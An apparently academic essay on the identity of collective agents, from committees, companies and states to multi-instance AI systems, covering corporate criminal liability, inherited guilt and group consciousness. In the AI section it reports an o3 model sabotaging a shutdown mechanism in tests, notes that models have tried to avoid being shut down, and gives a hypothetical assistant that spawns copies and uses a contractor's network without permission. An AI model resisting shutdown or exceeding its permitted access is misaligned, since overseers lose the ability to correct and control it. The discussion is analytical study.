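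Some things, such as the cash box or a seat at the UN, cannot go to both committees, but deciding who gets them doesn't require settling the question of identity. The Czechs and Slovaks divided most federal property two to one, roughly in line with their populations, without deciding that either state was Czechoslovakia.

Parfit's claim that any cause of continuity will do is less convincing for groups, because we usually care how the later group got its authority as well as whether it carries on the work. Suppose the neighbouring town's committee steals K's minute book and carries out every plan in it. The committee would fully continue K's purposes, but most people would object that nobody gave it the right to act for K.

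The Cleveland Browns suggest another difference between teams and people. Cleveland settled for the name and records, although the players and staff, who provided most of the continuity from one season to the next, left. Parfit could say that the supporters valued a different continuity, that of a team in their city that they had memories of, or that they cared too much about identity, as he thinks most of us do in our own case. But it is harder to show that the supporters were mistaken. If Terrone is right that a community's attitudes help determine which later group is the same band or team, then caring about the old Browns was part of what brought them back, whereas a person doesn't survive an operation because other people care whether he does.

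The borrower has less reason to care about identity for its own sake. He would take the money from either N or S, and learning that N is K would not help him if N's cash box were empty.

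## Responsibility, debts and moral standing after a pause or a move

A creditor can take his money from whoever has it, but most people think it unjust to punish anyone except the offender. A court that wants to punish a company for an old crime therefore has more reason than a creditor to ask whether it is still the same company. Since the crime, the company may have changed its owners, managers and business, or merged with a company that did nothing wrong.

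### What a company can survive in criminal law

American law has no explicit theory of corporate identity, but Diamantis (2022), in *Corporate Identity*, tries to work out the theory that its rules imply. He starts from what he calls the identity principle, that the law may punish only the person who committed the crime. If courts follow this principle, then when they hold a company criminally liable for an act committed years ago, they treat it as the same company that committed the act. So, for legal purposes, the changes a company can survive are those that leave its criminal liability in place.

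A company remains liable for its crimes after almost any change. It remains liable under new owners because the law treats it as separate from its shareholders, and after dismissing its managers because an employee's crime makes the employee and the company liable separately. It also remains liable if it improves its compliance programme, the training and checks meant to stop its staff from breaking the law. If two companies merge, the resulting company answers for the crimes of both. If a company turns a division into a separate company, prosecutors can probably charge either or both. Diamantis concludes that in law a company keeps its identity until it dies, for instance when a state revokes its charter or a court takes away all its assets.

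Even dissolution may not end a company's liability. Diamantis explains in *Successor Identity* (2019) that American courts used to treat a dissolved company like a dead defendant, whom nobody can prosecute. They later borrowed stricter rules from civil law, and now allow the prosecution of a dissolved company if state law permits it. Delaware, for example, keeps dissolved companies in existence for three years so that people can sue them.

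In the same article, Diamantis complains that automatic liability for successors bypasses the identity principle. If he is right, we can't always infer identity from liability, because courts sometimes punish one company for what another did. For example, if companies A and B merge to form C, C is liable for the crimes of both, but as with the two towns' committees, C can't be identical to both without contradiction.

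Diamantis (2019), in *Corporate Essence and Identity in Criminal Law*, avoids the contradiction much as Lewis did for splits. On his account, A, B and C share the same stages after the merger, so three companies occupy the same offices. He considers this a minor drawback. But a prosecutor can avoid it by saying that C is a successor and that the law makes successors answer for their predecessors. Delaware's merger statute fits this simpler reading, since it provides that the old companies' liabilities bind the new one "as if" it had incurred them itself.

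The argument that an agent is the same because it is still liable works better for changes inside a single company. When a company replaces its managers, it remains liable without a statute to transfer its guilt, and nobody suggests that a second company has appeared.

### Companies that reform

Diamantis also thinks automatic liability is bad policy. Suppose an employee of a small company commits a crime without its executives' knowledge. A larger company with an excellent compliance programme, also unaware of the crime, then takes over the small one and brings it up to its own standards. Under present law, the larger company can be punished, even though it could not have prevented the crime and has already made any reform a court might want.

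*The Market for Corporate Criminals* adds that inherited crimes are harder for a buyer to deal with than inherited debts. The cost of debts is limited, and the sale contract can require the seller to cover it. A criminal penalty could ruin the buyer, who cannot pass it back to the seller.

Diamantis's remedy is to make liability follow whatever feature of the organisation caused the crime, which he calls its criminal essence. A court would identify this feature, such as a ruthless sales culture or a gap in the company's checks, and then ask whether any present company has inherited it. Inheritance requires a causal link from the old company to the new one, so a company isn't liable just for having a similar culture.

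He illustrates this with an imaginary bank, Fells Wargo, loosely based on the Wells Fargo scandal of 2016. Its staff open many false accounts in customers' names. The bank then sells its wealth management division, renames itself "Fells Wargo Re-Established" and forces out its chief executive. Investigators find that retail staff opened the false accounts because they were under pressure to open eight accounts for every customer. The table compares the bank's three steps with two it could have taken instead.

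| What the bank does | Present American law | Diamantis's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its name | Still liable | Still liable |
| Forces out its chief executive | Still liable | Still liable, unless this changes the culture |
| Sells a division that the sales culture never reached | The bank is still liable. The buyer may be, depending on the form of the sale. | The bank is still liable, but the buyer is not |
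| Gets rid of the sales culture | Still liable | No longer liable to punishment |
| Merges with a bank whose culture replaces its own | The resulting bank is liable | The resulting bank is not liable |

In every case, the customers could still claim compensation, because the proposal covers only punishment.

One worry is that a company could commit a crime, keep the profits and then reform before anyone caught it. Diamantis replies that this could rarely work more than once, because a company that has really lost its criminal essence has also lost its tendency to commit that sort of crime. Legislators could also raise the penalties for companies that reform too late. He accepts that his proposal might deter companies somewhat less than the present rule, but expects it to encourage them to look for crimes they would otherwise prefer not to find.

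This seems reasonable as policy, but it doesn't work as an account of numerical identity. Suppose Fells Wargo also paid bribes, because nobody checked its accounts, and it later fixes its sales culture but not its accounting. On Diamantis's theory, the present bank is identical to the bank that paid the bribes but not to the bank that opened the false accounts, even though one bank did both. He suggests elsewhere that we should speak of identity for the purposes of criminal law, as distinct from contract law, but that doesn't help here because both offences are crimes.

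It seems better to treat the proposal as an account of when a company that still exists no longer deserves punishment. Diamantis compares a reformed company to someone who answers an accusation with "I'm a different person now." As he notes, such people usually mean that they no longer have the motives that led them to do it, not that somebody else did it.

He also suggests that time limits on prosecution may reflect the same idea, since the longer a person goes without reoffending, the more likely it is that the person has changed. This reasoning doesn't apply to a suspension. If the loan committee breaks the law and then does nothing for ten years, its clean record is no evidence of reform. Whether its criminal essence survives the suspension depends on where that essence lay. An unwritten habit of ignoring applicants from one side of the river might disappear if new members took over after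 the ten years, but an unlawful rule in the charter would still be there.

### How ordinary people judge

Diamantis bases his proposal partly on what ordinary people think. In *Normative judgments and individual essence*, De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues (2015) tested whether people think a thing is more likely to remain the same thing when it gets better than when it gets worse. They didn't ask about companies, so applying their results to companies is a guess.

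In one experiment, 234 people recruited online read about a band, a scientific paper, a nation, a university or a conference that changed from mostly good to mostly bad, or the reverse. For example, local governments in most regions of an imaginary country stopped teaching people to express their opinions freely and began teaching them to discriminate against one another. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the thing was no longer the same. The average rating was 5.67 when it got worse and 4.99 when it got better. A later experiment with 216 people and nearly the same design found a larger difference, 5.58 against 4.58.

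In another experiment, 244 people judged whether a conference and a scout club remained the same after becoming either more liberal or more conservative. Conservatives were more inclined than liberals to say that the organisation was no longer the same when it became more liberal, and less inclined when it became more conservative. The correlations were modest, at about 0.25 in each direction.

The last and largest experiment, with 640 participants, used a story about the Iserlohn Institute, an imaginary school in Nazi Germany that taught both ordinary academic subjects and Nazi ideology. Some participants read that the academic subjects were its real essence, and others read that the ideology was. In the story, a new rector then abolished either the academic subjects or the ideology. The table gives participants' average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the institute was no longer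 the same.

| What participants read about its essence | It now teaches only Nazi ideology | It now teaches only academic subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | 6.00 | 4.45 |
| Nazi ideology | 4.04 | 5.46 |

When people judge whether something is still the same, they seem to ask whether it has lost what was most central to it, not just whether it has become bad. They also seem to assume that what was central was good unless they hear otherwise. The bottom row matters most to Diamantis because it suggests that an organisation with a bad essence can lose its identity by improving. He also says that a change of administration alone did not have this effect, but the experiment as De Freitas and colleagues describe it doesn't show that, because the institute got a new rector in every version of the story.

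It is unclear which sense of "same" the participants had in mind. For instance, they had to say whether they agreed with someone who thinks that Bellshore is "no longer the same [country] it used to be" and that the original no longer exists. The second claim is about numerical identity, but people often say that a country isn't the same as it used to be without meaning that its national debt has vanished. The ratings were above the midpoint of 4 even for improvements. Taken literally, this means people tend to think that a university or a nation stops existing when most of it gets better. More plausibly, they were reporting a large change in its character. One could test this by asking whether Bellshore still owes the money it borrowed before the change.

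Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017), who study judgements about persons, say that their field has given numerical identity considerably less attention. Another limitation of the experiments on groups is that the effect isn't specific to agents. It also occurs with a scientific paper, and De Freitas and colleagues found that it was no stronger for the things people considered most like persons.

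Even if the participants did mean numerical identity, their answers would be evidence about it only if such judgements help determine whether a group is still the same group. On Terrone's account they may, because a community's shared understanding settles whether a band is still the same band. But liberals and conservatives who disagree about the scout club don't yet share an understanding of it. On the other accounts, people can be wrong about whether a group has survived, just as they can be wrong about its age.

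The results are more useful for predicting when the public will keep blaming an organisation. Diamantis argues that criminal law should take account of these judgments, because it is supposed to express the public's view of who deserves punishment. A company that replaces its leaders and reforms after a scandal may persuade its customers that it is a new company, even though it cannot persuade a court.

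### Who owes the loan?

Suppose that the loan committee has been silent for ten years and then resumes under its old charter. If it was dormant, it is the same committee that made the promise, and it ought to keep it. But even if the promise was a contract, an English court might now refuse to enforce it, because a claim for breach of an ordinary contract normally has to begin within six years of the breach.

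Suppose instead that the committee never paused, but newcomers have replaced all five members under the charter's rules. On most accounts, the committee owes the loan because it made the promise and still exists, even though the newcomers promised nothing. But if the committee is identical to its members, then A, B, C, D and E made the promise, and if anybody owes the loan, they do.

English law sometimes comes close to this view. A private club that has not become a company usually isn't a legal person, so it can't be a party to a contract, and members who authorise a contract on its behalf may be personally liable. If five friends founded the loan committee privately, the borrower might have a claim against A, who gave up her seat years ago, but not against the current members. If the town set it up as a legal person, his claim would be against the committee rather than A.

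A debt can also pass to a successor, as it did when the loan board took over from the committee. This works because the borrower needs the money, no matter who provides it. Some promises can't be passed on this way. If a painter dies owing rent to his landlord and a portrait to a client, his estate can pay the rent, but his daughter can't paint the portrait he promised.

### Can a successor inherit guilt?

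Suppose the committee secretly turned people down for years because of their religion. The town finds out, dissolves the committee and gives its cash box and its debts to the loan board, whose members had no part in the discrimination. The board can compensate the people who were turned down, open the files and admit what happened. But if those people want an apology from the body that wronged them, the board seems to be in the same position as the painter's daughter.

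The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1968 that liability can pass from one party to another but guilt cannot. It may be right to make a father pay for a window his son broke, but that doesn't make the father guilty of breaking it. On this view, the board inherits a duty to compensate but no guilt. It would acquire guilt of its own if it kept turning people down for the same reason or refused to pay.

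This may seem to make guilt too easy to escape. If the old members dissolved the committee, founded the board and carried on as before, hardly anyone would accept that the board was innocent. Company law has a similar problem with debts. According to Financier Worldwide's *Inheriting the wind*, a company that buys another's assets normally doesn't take on its liabilities, but courts make exceptions, including when the buyer is a mere continuation of the old business or when the deal was meant to evade the liabilities.

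Feinberg's view can account for the dishonest board's guilt without treating any of it as inherited. The members are guilty of what they did on the committee and of trying to hide it. The organised group that ran the fund can also persist when its legal form changes, as happens when a company reincorporates by merger. If the group itself turned people down, it still exists under a new name and is still guilty. The honest board is innocent because the people, their habits and their way of working have all gone.

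Germany after 1945 shows how hard it can be to tell from a state's conduct whether it accepts guilt or only liability. In 1952 West Germany agreed to pay Israel three billion marks in goods and services. It could have paid as the state that had committed the crimes or as that state's successor, and the payments would have been the same. East Germany regarded itself as a new state and refused to pay. In April 1990 its first freely elected parliament accepted joint responsibility for the persecution and murder of the Jews and asked Jews for forgiveness.

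If East Germany was a new state in 1949, it could not have been guilty of crimes committed before then. But its parliament asked for forgiveness in the name of its citizens, and some of the older ones had taken part in the crimes or stood by. One could say that the rest were ashamed of what their country had done and took on a duty to remember it, neither of which requires guilt.

A group that persists doesn't lose its guilt just because its members leave. Pettit has argued that a group agent can be fit to be held responsible in its own right if it understands the choice it faces and controls what it does. He worries that if we hold only individuals responsible, there may be nobody to blame. With three conditions, for example, the loan committee's voting procedure can produce a conclusion that every member rejects. If that conclusion led to a serious wrong even though each member had voted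 honestly and carefully, only the committee could be at fault.

Punishing the committee after all its members have changed will hurt people who did nothing wrong, because a fine comes out of the cash box and future borrowers pay it. This is a good reason for a court to be lenient, but it doesn't show that the committee is innocent, and it applies almost as strongly on the day after the offence.

### Can stopping a collective agent wrong it?

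In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit deny that people must owe a committee something, such as not stopping it without a good reason, just because it can owe things to them. They count group agents as persons of a kind because such agents can make and honour commitments. But they also hold that something is good only if it is good for individual human beings or other sentient creatures. They conclude that groups should have whatever rights serve the interests of individuals, and no others. A company may own property, for example, because people are better off when companies can.

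On this view, suspending the loan committee could wrong the borrower, or a secretary who loses her wages, but it could not wrong the committee. Transferring the committee to five new members would be acceptable as long as it treated the old members fairly and did not harm borrowers. Whether the result was the same committee or a successor would matter only if it made a difference to some person.

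States are a harder case. It seems natural to say that the countries that partitioned Poland wronged Poland itself, and not just many Poles. An individualist can reply that Poles had a strong interest in governing themselves together, which required a state. This explains most of the wrong, and perhaps all of it. If the citizens of a state freely and unanimously voted to dissolve it and join their neighbour, hardly anyone would say that they had wronged the state. Such a vote is also a problem for anyone who thinks that having goals is enough for moral standing, since the state might have had many unfinished plans.

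List and Pettit's principle would give a group standing of its own if the group itself were sentient. Danaher and Petersen distinguish two ways individuals can unite (*In Defence of the Hivemind Society*). A group has rational unity if its members' beliefs, goals and deliberation fit together into those of a single agent. It has phenomenological unity if its members in some sense have the same experience, such as seeing or feeling the same thing. Both come in degrees. The loan committee has a good deal of rational unity, but there is no sign that its members have a single shared experience when they turn down a loan.

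#### Schwitzgebel on the United States

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Materialists think people are made entirely of physical stuff, so what makes them conscious must be how that stuff is organised. Schwitzgebel asks us to imagine intelligent aliens with unusual bodies. One species has a brain spread across detachable limbs, which stay connected by light signals. Another looks like a woolly mammoth, but its head contains millions of insects instead of nerve cells. If these aliens talked and behaved as intelligently as we do, denying that they were conscious would seem like prejudice.

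The United States is also spread out and has smaller creatures as its parts. These exchange enormous amounts of information, and the country as a whole monitors its surroundings, defends itself and pursues goals. Schwitzgebel argues that materialists have no principled reason to count the aliens as conscious but not the United States. Danaher and Petersen point out that if he and the materialists are both right, nearly all of us already belong to a phenomenologically unified hivemind. His conclusion is conditional on materialism, so someone certain that the United States has no experiences could treat the argument as a reason to doubt materialism.

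If the United States is conscious, a complete halt to communication between Americans might be something like a general anaesthetic for it. This need not do serious harm if activity soon resumed, since people are not usually worse off for having slept. If activity never resumed, the halt would be more like death. A transfer to new members or a new medium would be harmless as long as the organisation remained equally rich, because in the story of the aliens it makes no difference whether the parts are insects or nerve cells. This reasoning has little bearing on the loan committee, because five people who exchange a few votes a month fall far short of the complexity that Schwitzgebel's argument relies on.

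#### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory implies that whether a system is conscious depends on its physical makeup, not just on what it does. The theory identifies consciousness with integrated information, which is roughly how much the parts of a system together constrain its past and future states, beyond what they do separately. A system in which influence runs in only one direction has no integrated information, but it can give the same outputs as a system with feedback. So on this theory, two systems can behave alike when only one of them is conscious.

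When the loan committee votes by post, influence runs only from A towards E, at least if nobody learns the result, whereas at a meeting it runs in every direction. The votes might be the same either way, but the postal arrangement has no integrated information. So on this theory, changing how a group communicates could in principle end its consciousness without changing its decisions.

The theory also distinguishes between two kinds of pause, because it holds that consciousness depends on what the parts of a system could do to one another, whether or not they are doing anything at the moment. Tononi accepts that a brain could be conscious while its nerve cells were silent, provided they could still respond. If something disabled them, consciousness would cease. If a group were conscious, an idle period like the committee's evenings at home might therefore leave its consciousness intact, while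 dormancy, in which no message gets a response, would end it.

An ordinary group isn't conscious on this theory, because of a further principle called exclusion. When systems overlap, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious. The parts of a person's brain affect one another far more richly than the members of a committee do, so the members are conscious and the committee is not. In a 2018 paper, List relies on this principle to argue tentatively that group agents have no experiences. He thinks this bears on their moral status, and it fits well with what he and Pettit say about rights. If he is right, pausing or moving a company could wrong the people affected, but not the company itself.

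List is right to be tentative, because the theory is very controversial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that it implies some simple grids of electronic components are more conscious than a human, and Tononi accepted this result. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling the theory pseudoscience. Schwitzgebel's argument also casts doubt on exclusion, since it seems odd that an alien with insects in its head would lose its consciousness if the insects' brains turned out to be slightly more integrated than anyone had thought.

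Suppose engineers linked five people's brains so thoroughly that the whole had more integrated information than any one of them. Exclusion implies that the five would stop being separate subjects and a single new subject would replace them. This resembles the extreme hivemind that Danaher and Petersen describe, whose members have dissolved into the collective and have no moral value of their own. List and Pettit's principle would then protect the collective, because it would be the only sentient creature there. Cutting the links would end its existence, even if five healthy people woke up afterwards.

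## AI systems made of many models and running copies

Programmers regularly join many running copies of AI models into one system, which may be a collective agent. Its operators can stop it, copy it or change the models it runs on far more easily than a town could do the same to a committee.

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn input text into output text. An instance is one running use of a model, such as a single conversation. Perrier and Bennett (2026) explain in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* that the model is stateless, so each call to it starts with only the current input. Programmers therefore add a scaffold, software that stores notes, puts some of them into the model's input and carries out the actions that the output specifies.

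Suppose that model instances with scaffolds now hold all five seats on the loan committee, and that the charter allows this. They do nothing between calls, so the committee may stop and start hundreds of times in an afternoon. These pauses threaten its identity no more than the days when the voting sheet was in the post. The town's programmer can also copy a member by duplicating its notes and starting another instance, or change a member's model by changing a setting. These cases are harder to assess because it is unclear what has to stay the same.

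### Trunks and roots

In an AI system, the things that might count as the individual can be separated from one another. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2025 that people nonetheless tend to assume an AI system is an individual in the way a human being is. When we read that Reinhold Messner climbed Everest, we don't ask whether his body, his mind or his love of mountaineering reached the summit, because in a person these go together.

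Kulveit compares this to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Each tree is an individual in the sense that it can be cut down while the rest stay standing, but in another sense the whole grove is a single organism. If a gardener planted a clone of Pando elsewhere, or grafted a branch from a different aspen onto one of its trunks, whether the new growth was part of Pando would depend on whether we identify Pando by its genes, roots or trunks.

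The candidates for the agent in an AI system include the weights, a single conversation, the character a model displays across conversations, and a group of instances that work together. The table shows roughly what happens to each.

| Candidate | Everything stops for a year | An operator copies it | A different model takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | They stay in storage | The same weights are in two places | They play no further part |
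| A conversation | It can resume from its transcript | Two conversations share a past | It can continue, perhaps in another style |
| A character | It can reappear | Both copies display it | It survives only if the new model displays it |
| A group of instances | It is dormant if its roles and records remain | Two groups share a past | It may survive, as a committee survives new members |

The weights could not owe the borrower his loan, because many unrelated customers may use the same weights, and a promise made by one customer's system doesn't bind the others. Like a charter, the weights describe a type of agent, not a particular one. A character has the same problem. So the conversation or the group seems a better candidate for the agent that owes the loan.

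Kulveit thinks the assumption of human-like individuality leads people to expect too much stability from AI systems and to overlook how easily instances might coordinate. He suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making your hands duel. A real fight is hard because each hand has too much information about the other. Five instances of one model may be similarly bad at checking one another, so it is unclear whether they count as five members of a collective or one.

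### Counting agents by their goals

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a way to count AI agents and illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case set in 2030. A homeowner lets an AI assistant fix his slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and send small, cheap models to examine nearby networks. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then some of the instances no longer exist, and nobody can say which agent was responsible or how many agents there were.

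Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs two kinds of identification for AI systems. Thin identity connects each action of an AI system to a human being who may have to answer for it. Thick identity sorts AI systems into separate, lasting agents, each with a coherent set of goals. They think thin identity is not enough because owners can't foresee or supervise everything their systems do. In their view, the law must also influence the systems directly, by making it harder for them to achieve their goals when they cause harm. They argue that this would work whether or not the systems are conscious.

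A penalty has to fall on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame when either of them does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. But if both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes while Betty carries on. The law should treat the indifferent twins as two agents and the cooperative twins as one.

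We should count agents by looking for beliefs and desires that work together to produce action, an approach that Arbel and colleagues trace to Locke. If all the copies of an AI assistant want a broken connection fixed and don't mind which of them fixes it, they may be a single agent. They are rivals if each copy wants to be the one that fixes it. This second kind of goal is called indexical. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro has an indexical goal, because she won't be satisfied if her friend climbs it instead.

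If we count agents this way, a group can be too united to be a collective agent. If the five instances on the loan committee share every goal, they are perhaps one agent with five parts that are not themselves agents. A committee fits the definition better if its members have some aims of their own but its procedures make it act coherently.

The method also affects what it takes to preserve an agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to keeping the weights of retired models, partly because models in tests have tried to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this will reassure an agent only if what the company keeps shares the agent's goals. If the agent is an instance with its own task and notes, storing the weights doesn't preserve it.

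Experiments by Palisade Research have been cited as evidence that some models treat their copies as relevant to their own survival. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 trials. When the researchers added to the instructions that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again, resistance increased among models that had already resisted. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show what a model counts as itself, because changing a model's instructions can alter its behaviour for many reasons.

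#### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues accept that inspection often can't reveal the relevant bundles of goals. Nobody can identify them from the weights, and instances that behave alike may have different goals. An agent may also receive new weights, instructions and conversations over time, and they concede that appealing to psychological continuity doesn't settle how much of this change it can undergo and remain the same agent.

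The proposed solution is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. Its first AI manager would receive a secret digital key and could issue tokens that grant limited powers. One instance might have permission to inspect network settings, and another to spend up to $100. If an instance acted with a valid token, the law would treat the action as the A-corp's own, so nobody would have to establish whether the same instance had also carried out earlier actions.

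A public record of owners provides thin identity. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop without further help from the law, because an AI system needs money and computing power to do almost anything. A manager who controls an A-corp's resources will give broad powers only to systems that share its goals, since other systems might spend the money on something else. Managers will sometimes choose badly, but an A-corp whose members pursue conflicting goals will tend to run out of money and disappear, so the survivors should behave like coherent agents.

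This is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet. Human companies face similar pressures, and some last for decades even though their departments work against each other.

### Pausing an A-corp and changing its models

Suppose the loan fund is an A-corp, run by instances of several models, and it promises the borrower a loan. Its owner then stops every instance. Two years later, she gives the key to instances of other models from other suppliers.

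Legally, the A-corp that made the promise still exists and must keep it. Arbel and colleagues propose that for an AI agent "survival is the persistence of the A-corp". This definition has the advantage that anyone can check the register, which is easier than checking what a model treats as its own survival. Arbel and colleagues also say that replacing every instance need not frustrate a goal if the A-corp persists and keeps pursuing it.

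If we count agents by their goals, though, the answer can be different:

| What happens after the pause | The A-corp | The agent, counted by its goals |
|---|---|---|
| The old models resume from their old notes | The same | Probably the same |
| New models take over the notes and pursue the same goals | The same | Plausibly the same, though it is unclear how much change is too much |
| New models take over and pursue different goals | The same | Different |
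| The old models resume, but under a newly registered A-corp | Different | Plausibly the same |

Arbel and colleagues can accept that legal identity and goals sometimes diverge, since they expect incentives and competition to realign them. But those pressures work through the managers who guard the key, and there are no managers during a pause. The owner chooses the next ones and may pick models with different goals. The A-corp is therefore least likely to track a single coherent agent across a pause, which is where we most wanted its help.

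The possibility of such a change may also weaken deterrence beforehand. If the managers expect other models to replace them next month, a fine that the A-corp will pay next year does little to obstruct their goals. The borrower is in a better position because his claim against the A-corp doesn't depend on its managers' goals.

### An agent built to outlast its model

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, describe working software for an agent that can change its model and move between computers. They divide the agent into a part that lasts and parts that operators can replace. The lasting part at time *t* is

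*P*ₜ = (*I*ₜ, *M*ₜ, *B*ₜ)

where *I* is a record of the agent's identity, including its name, relationships and values. *M* is its private memory and unfinished work, and *B* is its "body", which consists of its code, standing prompts, tools and policies. Operators can replace the model, the software that runs it (for example, OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code), the host computer, and the chat accounts through which people reach the agent.

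The lasting part can change too, but not simply because the agent moves. In an ordinary move, *I* and *B* stay at the same version, and the new memory has to continue the old one in a way that someone can check. New code or a new identity record needs separate authorisation. The move, or migration, has six steps:

1. **Stop and fence.** The old installation stops taking on work. The system advances a counter called the authority epoch, so that anything still using the old number loses its authority.
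2. **Checkpoint.** The system records the identity version, code revision, memory and unfinished tasks. As with the two cash boxes, the parts of the record need to fit together.
3. **Validate.** It checks the record for damage and checks that the new host can do what the tasks require.
4. **Bind.** It connects the agent to its new model, accounts and passwords.
5. **Rehydrate.** It loads the identity record, memory and code, and opens new conversations.
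6. **Verify and resume.** It checks the result, obtains a new epoch number and continues the same tasks.

The epoch number is needed because a name can't distinguish an agent from its copy. If someone copies the agent's folder to two servers, both copies have the same name, identifier and memories. Under Zhao and Zhao's rules, at most one may act as the continuing agent, and the other is a replica or the start of a new agent. If the old installation restarts after the move, the system rejects its work. An operator can cancel the move and return to the old installation, but only after confirming that the new one is not active.

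This would have avoided the stalemate between the two rival committees that restarted from the same minute book, because only one would have had a current number. It works only if everyone respects the numbers. Zhao and Zhao don't cover malicious copies that have their own working passwords, because a service such as Slack or Telegram doesn't check the epoch before delivering a message.

In the longest test, an agent that was already in use moved from a laptop to a desktop and back. It then switched from Codex to Claude Code, changing models as well, and finally from Slack to Telegram. Its identity record, memory, code and the identifiers of 22 past tasks survived, though it had no unfinished work at the time. In a separate test, an agent tidied four records on a laptop, paused, and calculated the totals on a desktop.

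They also ran five round trips between Codex and another system, Muse, in which each agent had to remember some facts and finish a small calculation. All five succeeded on the first attempt, as did five comparable tasks without a move. In another trial, they killed the program that was waiting for Muse's reply. Its replacement completed the task once, and the system rejected a reply labelled for the earlier attempt.

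The tasks were simple and a person supervised the Muse trials, so these results show that the records and safeguards worked in a few favourable cases. Zhao and Zhao don't claim that an agent behaves the same way after its model changes, or that every task can move. They use "identity" in a functional sense, "without claims of consciousness, personhood or metaphysical persistence", and they leave open how one agent could run in several places at once or combine memories that have diverged.

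Someone who does want to claim numerical identity could still use their design, which combines Rust's emphasis on an orderly process with something like the US Army's control over which unit may continue a lineage. In the loan committee, the charter and minute book would be the lasting part, and the models filling its seats could be replaced. But authorisation may settle only who is allowed to act. If the town tossed a coin to decide which of two perfect copies to authorise, it is hard to believe that the toss identified the original committee.

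Zhao and Zhao write about single agents, but Xie's *Dalek* (2026) describes a system that is more plainly a group. Its models, tools and people are all "actors" that exchange messages. No actor has a special status, so an operator can replace a model or add another. A ledger of past events carries the system's identity and allows it to recover after a failure. Xie says the ledger is necessary because a model's output is partly random, so running it again from the start would not reproduce what happened. Similarly, if the loan committee lost its minutes, it couldn't recover its promise by asking the same models to consider the same application.

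### Knowing a fact and using it

After a move, an operator might check an agent's identity by asking it questions. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, found that correct answers can be misleading. They wrote identity records for sixteen imaginary agents, installed each record with three configurations of OpenAI models, and gave each of the 48 combinations 32 tests, for a total of 1,536 responses. The records included the agent's name, its mission, how it should address its human collaborator, and its "direct parent", the identity immediately before it in its lineage.

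In some tests, the agent had to give one fact at a time. In another, it had to say in four sentences who it was, where it came from, what it was there to do and how it addressed its collaborator. The table shows how many responses contained the exact words from the record.

| Fact | When asked for it directly | In the self-portrait |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's name | 48 of 48 | 14 of 48 |
| Its direct parent | 48 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
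| Its form of address for its collaborator | 48 of 48 | 42 of 48 |

In 39 of the 48 self-portraits, the agent mentioned the label of its software body, which wasn't its own name. Zhao and Zhao retested eight of the profiles with one model. When the request for a self-portrait listed the three facts to include, the number of responses with all three rose from none to seven. When they instead changed the labels in the startup text, the number with the agent's full name rose from one to seven, but none mentioned the parent.

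The missing parent may not be a mistake, because "Where do you come from?" is a vague question. A person can answer it with the name of a town without having forgotten her mother. In a further comparison, though, the model also did worse at combining facts about itself (66.4% on average) than facts about an unrelated project (90.6%). An AI judge gave those scores, and judges can differ considerably. On one set of answers from the main study, a Claude judge's average was 12.5 percentage points lower than an OpenAI judge's.

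The study is also limited because Zhao and Zhao took only one response for each combination and test, and designed the follow-ups after seeing the first results. Most importantly, no agent moved or changed its model, so the study doesn't show whether identity survives a transfer. It does give a reason to test a restarted committee on its decisions, because a committee might name the borrower correctly when asked about its promises and then lend the money it promised him to somebody else.

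### Members that run in turn

Perrier and Bennett's 2026 paper explains how this could happen. They treat an agent's identity as a set of components, such as its name, role, goals and constraints. A component is active at a given step if it is present in a form that can affect the model's next output, so a stored note that the scaffold hasn't retrieved is not active.

They then consider a window of several steps. The components *occur* in the window if each is active at some step, and they are *co-instantiated* if all of them are active together in at least one step. Co-instantiation implies occurrence, but not the reverse. If one component is active only at even-numbered steps and another only at odd-numbered steps, both occur in every window of two or more steps, but they are never active together. If we score the agent by the proportion of windows that meet each condition, it gets 1 for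 occurrence and 0 for co-instantiation.

The loan committee could have this problem if its members run in turn. Suppose the cash box contains 100. The committee has promised 30 to the borrower and must keep 50 in reserve, so it can safely lend 20 more. A new applicant asks for 40.

| What is active when a member decides | Money that seems available | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Only the promise | 100 − 30 = 70 | Lend 40 |
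| Only the reserve rule | 100 − 50 = 50 | Lend 40 |
| Both | 100 − 30 − 50 = 20 | Refuse |

If some members have only the promise in their input and the rest have only the reserve rule, the committee will unanimously approve a loan it can't afford. An inspector who asked all the members about the committee's commitments would hear about both the promise and the rule. Voting doesn't help, because it combines only the members' conclusions, not their reasons. It would help if each member wrote the relevant figures on the voting sheet before passing it on, so that the last to decide could see both.

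Perrier and Bennett discuss single agents, so their definitions need some adjustment for groups. If the members ran at once, the promise and the reserve rule would be active at the same moment but in different instances, and the committee would still approve the loan. The problem is that the information doesn't come together anywhere in the process that produces the decision, not that the members run in turn.

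This doesn't directly threaten the committee's identity, since a committee can forget a rule or break a promise and still exist. But if a group could never apply its commitments to a single decision, we might doubt that it was consistent enough to be an agent, even if it could list them all.

### Is there a stable agent to preserve?

In an earlier paper, Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, raised a more basic objection. They argue that agents built on language models struggle to meet the conditions for being identifiable agents at all:

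- **Identifiability.** We can tell what is part of the agent and what is not.
- **Continuity.** It remains the same agent during a single run.
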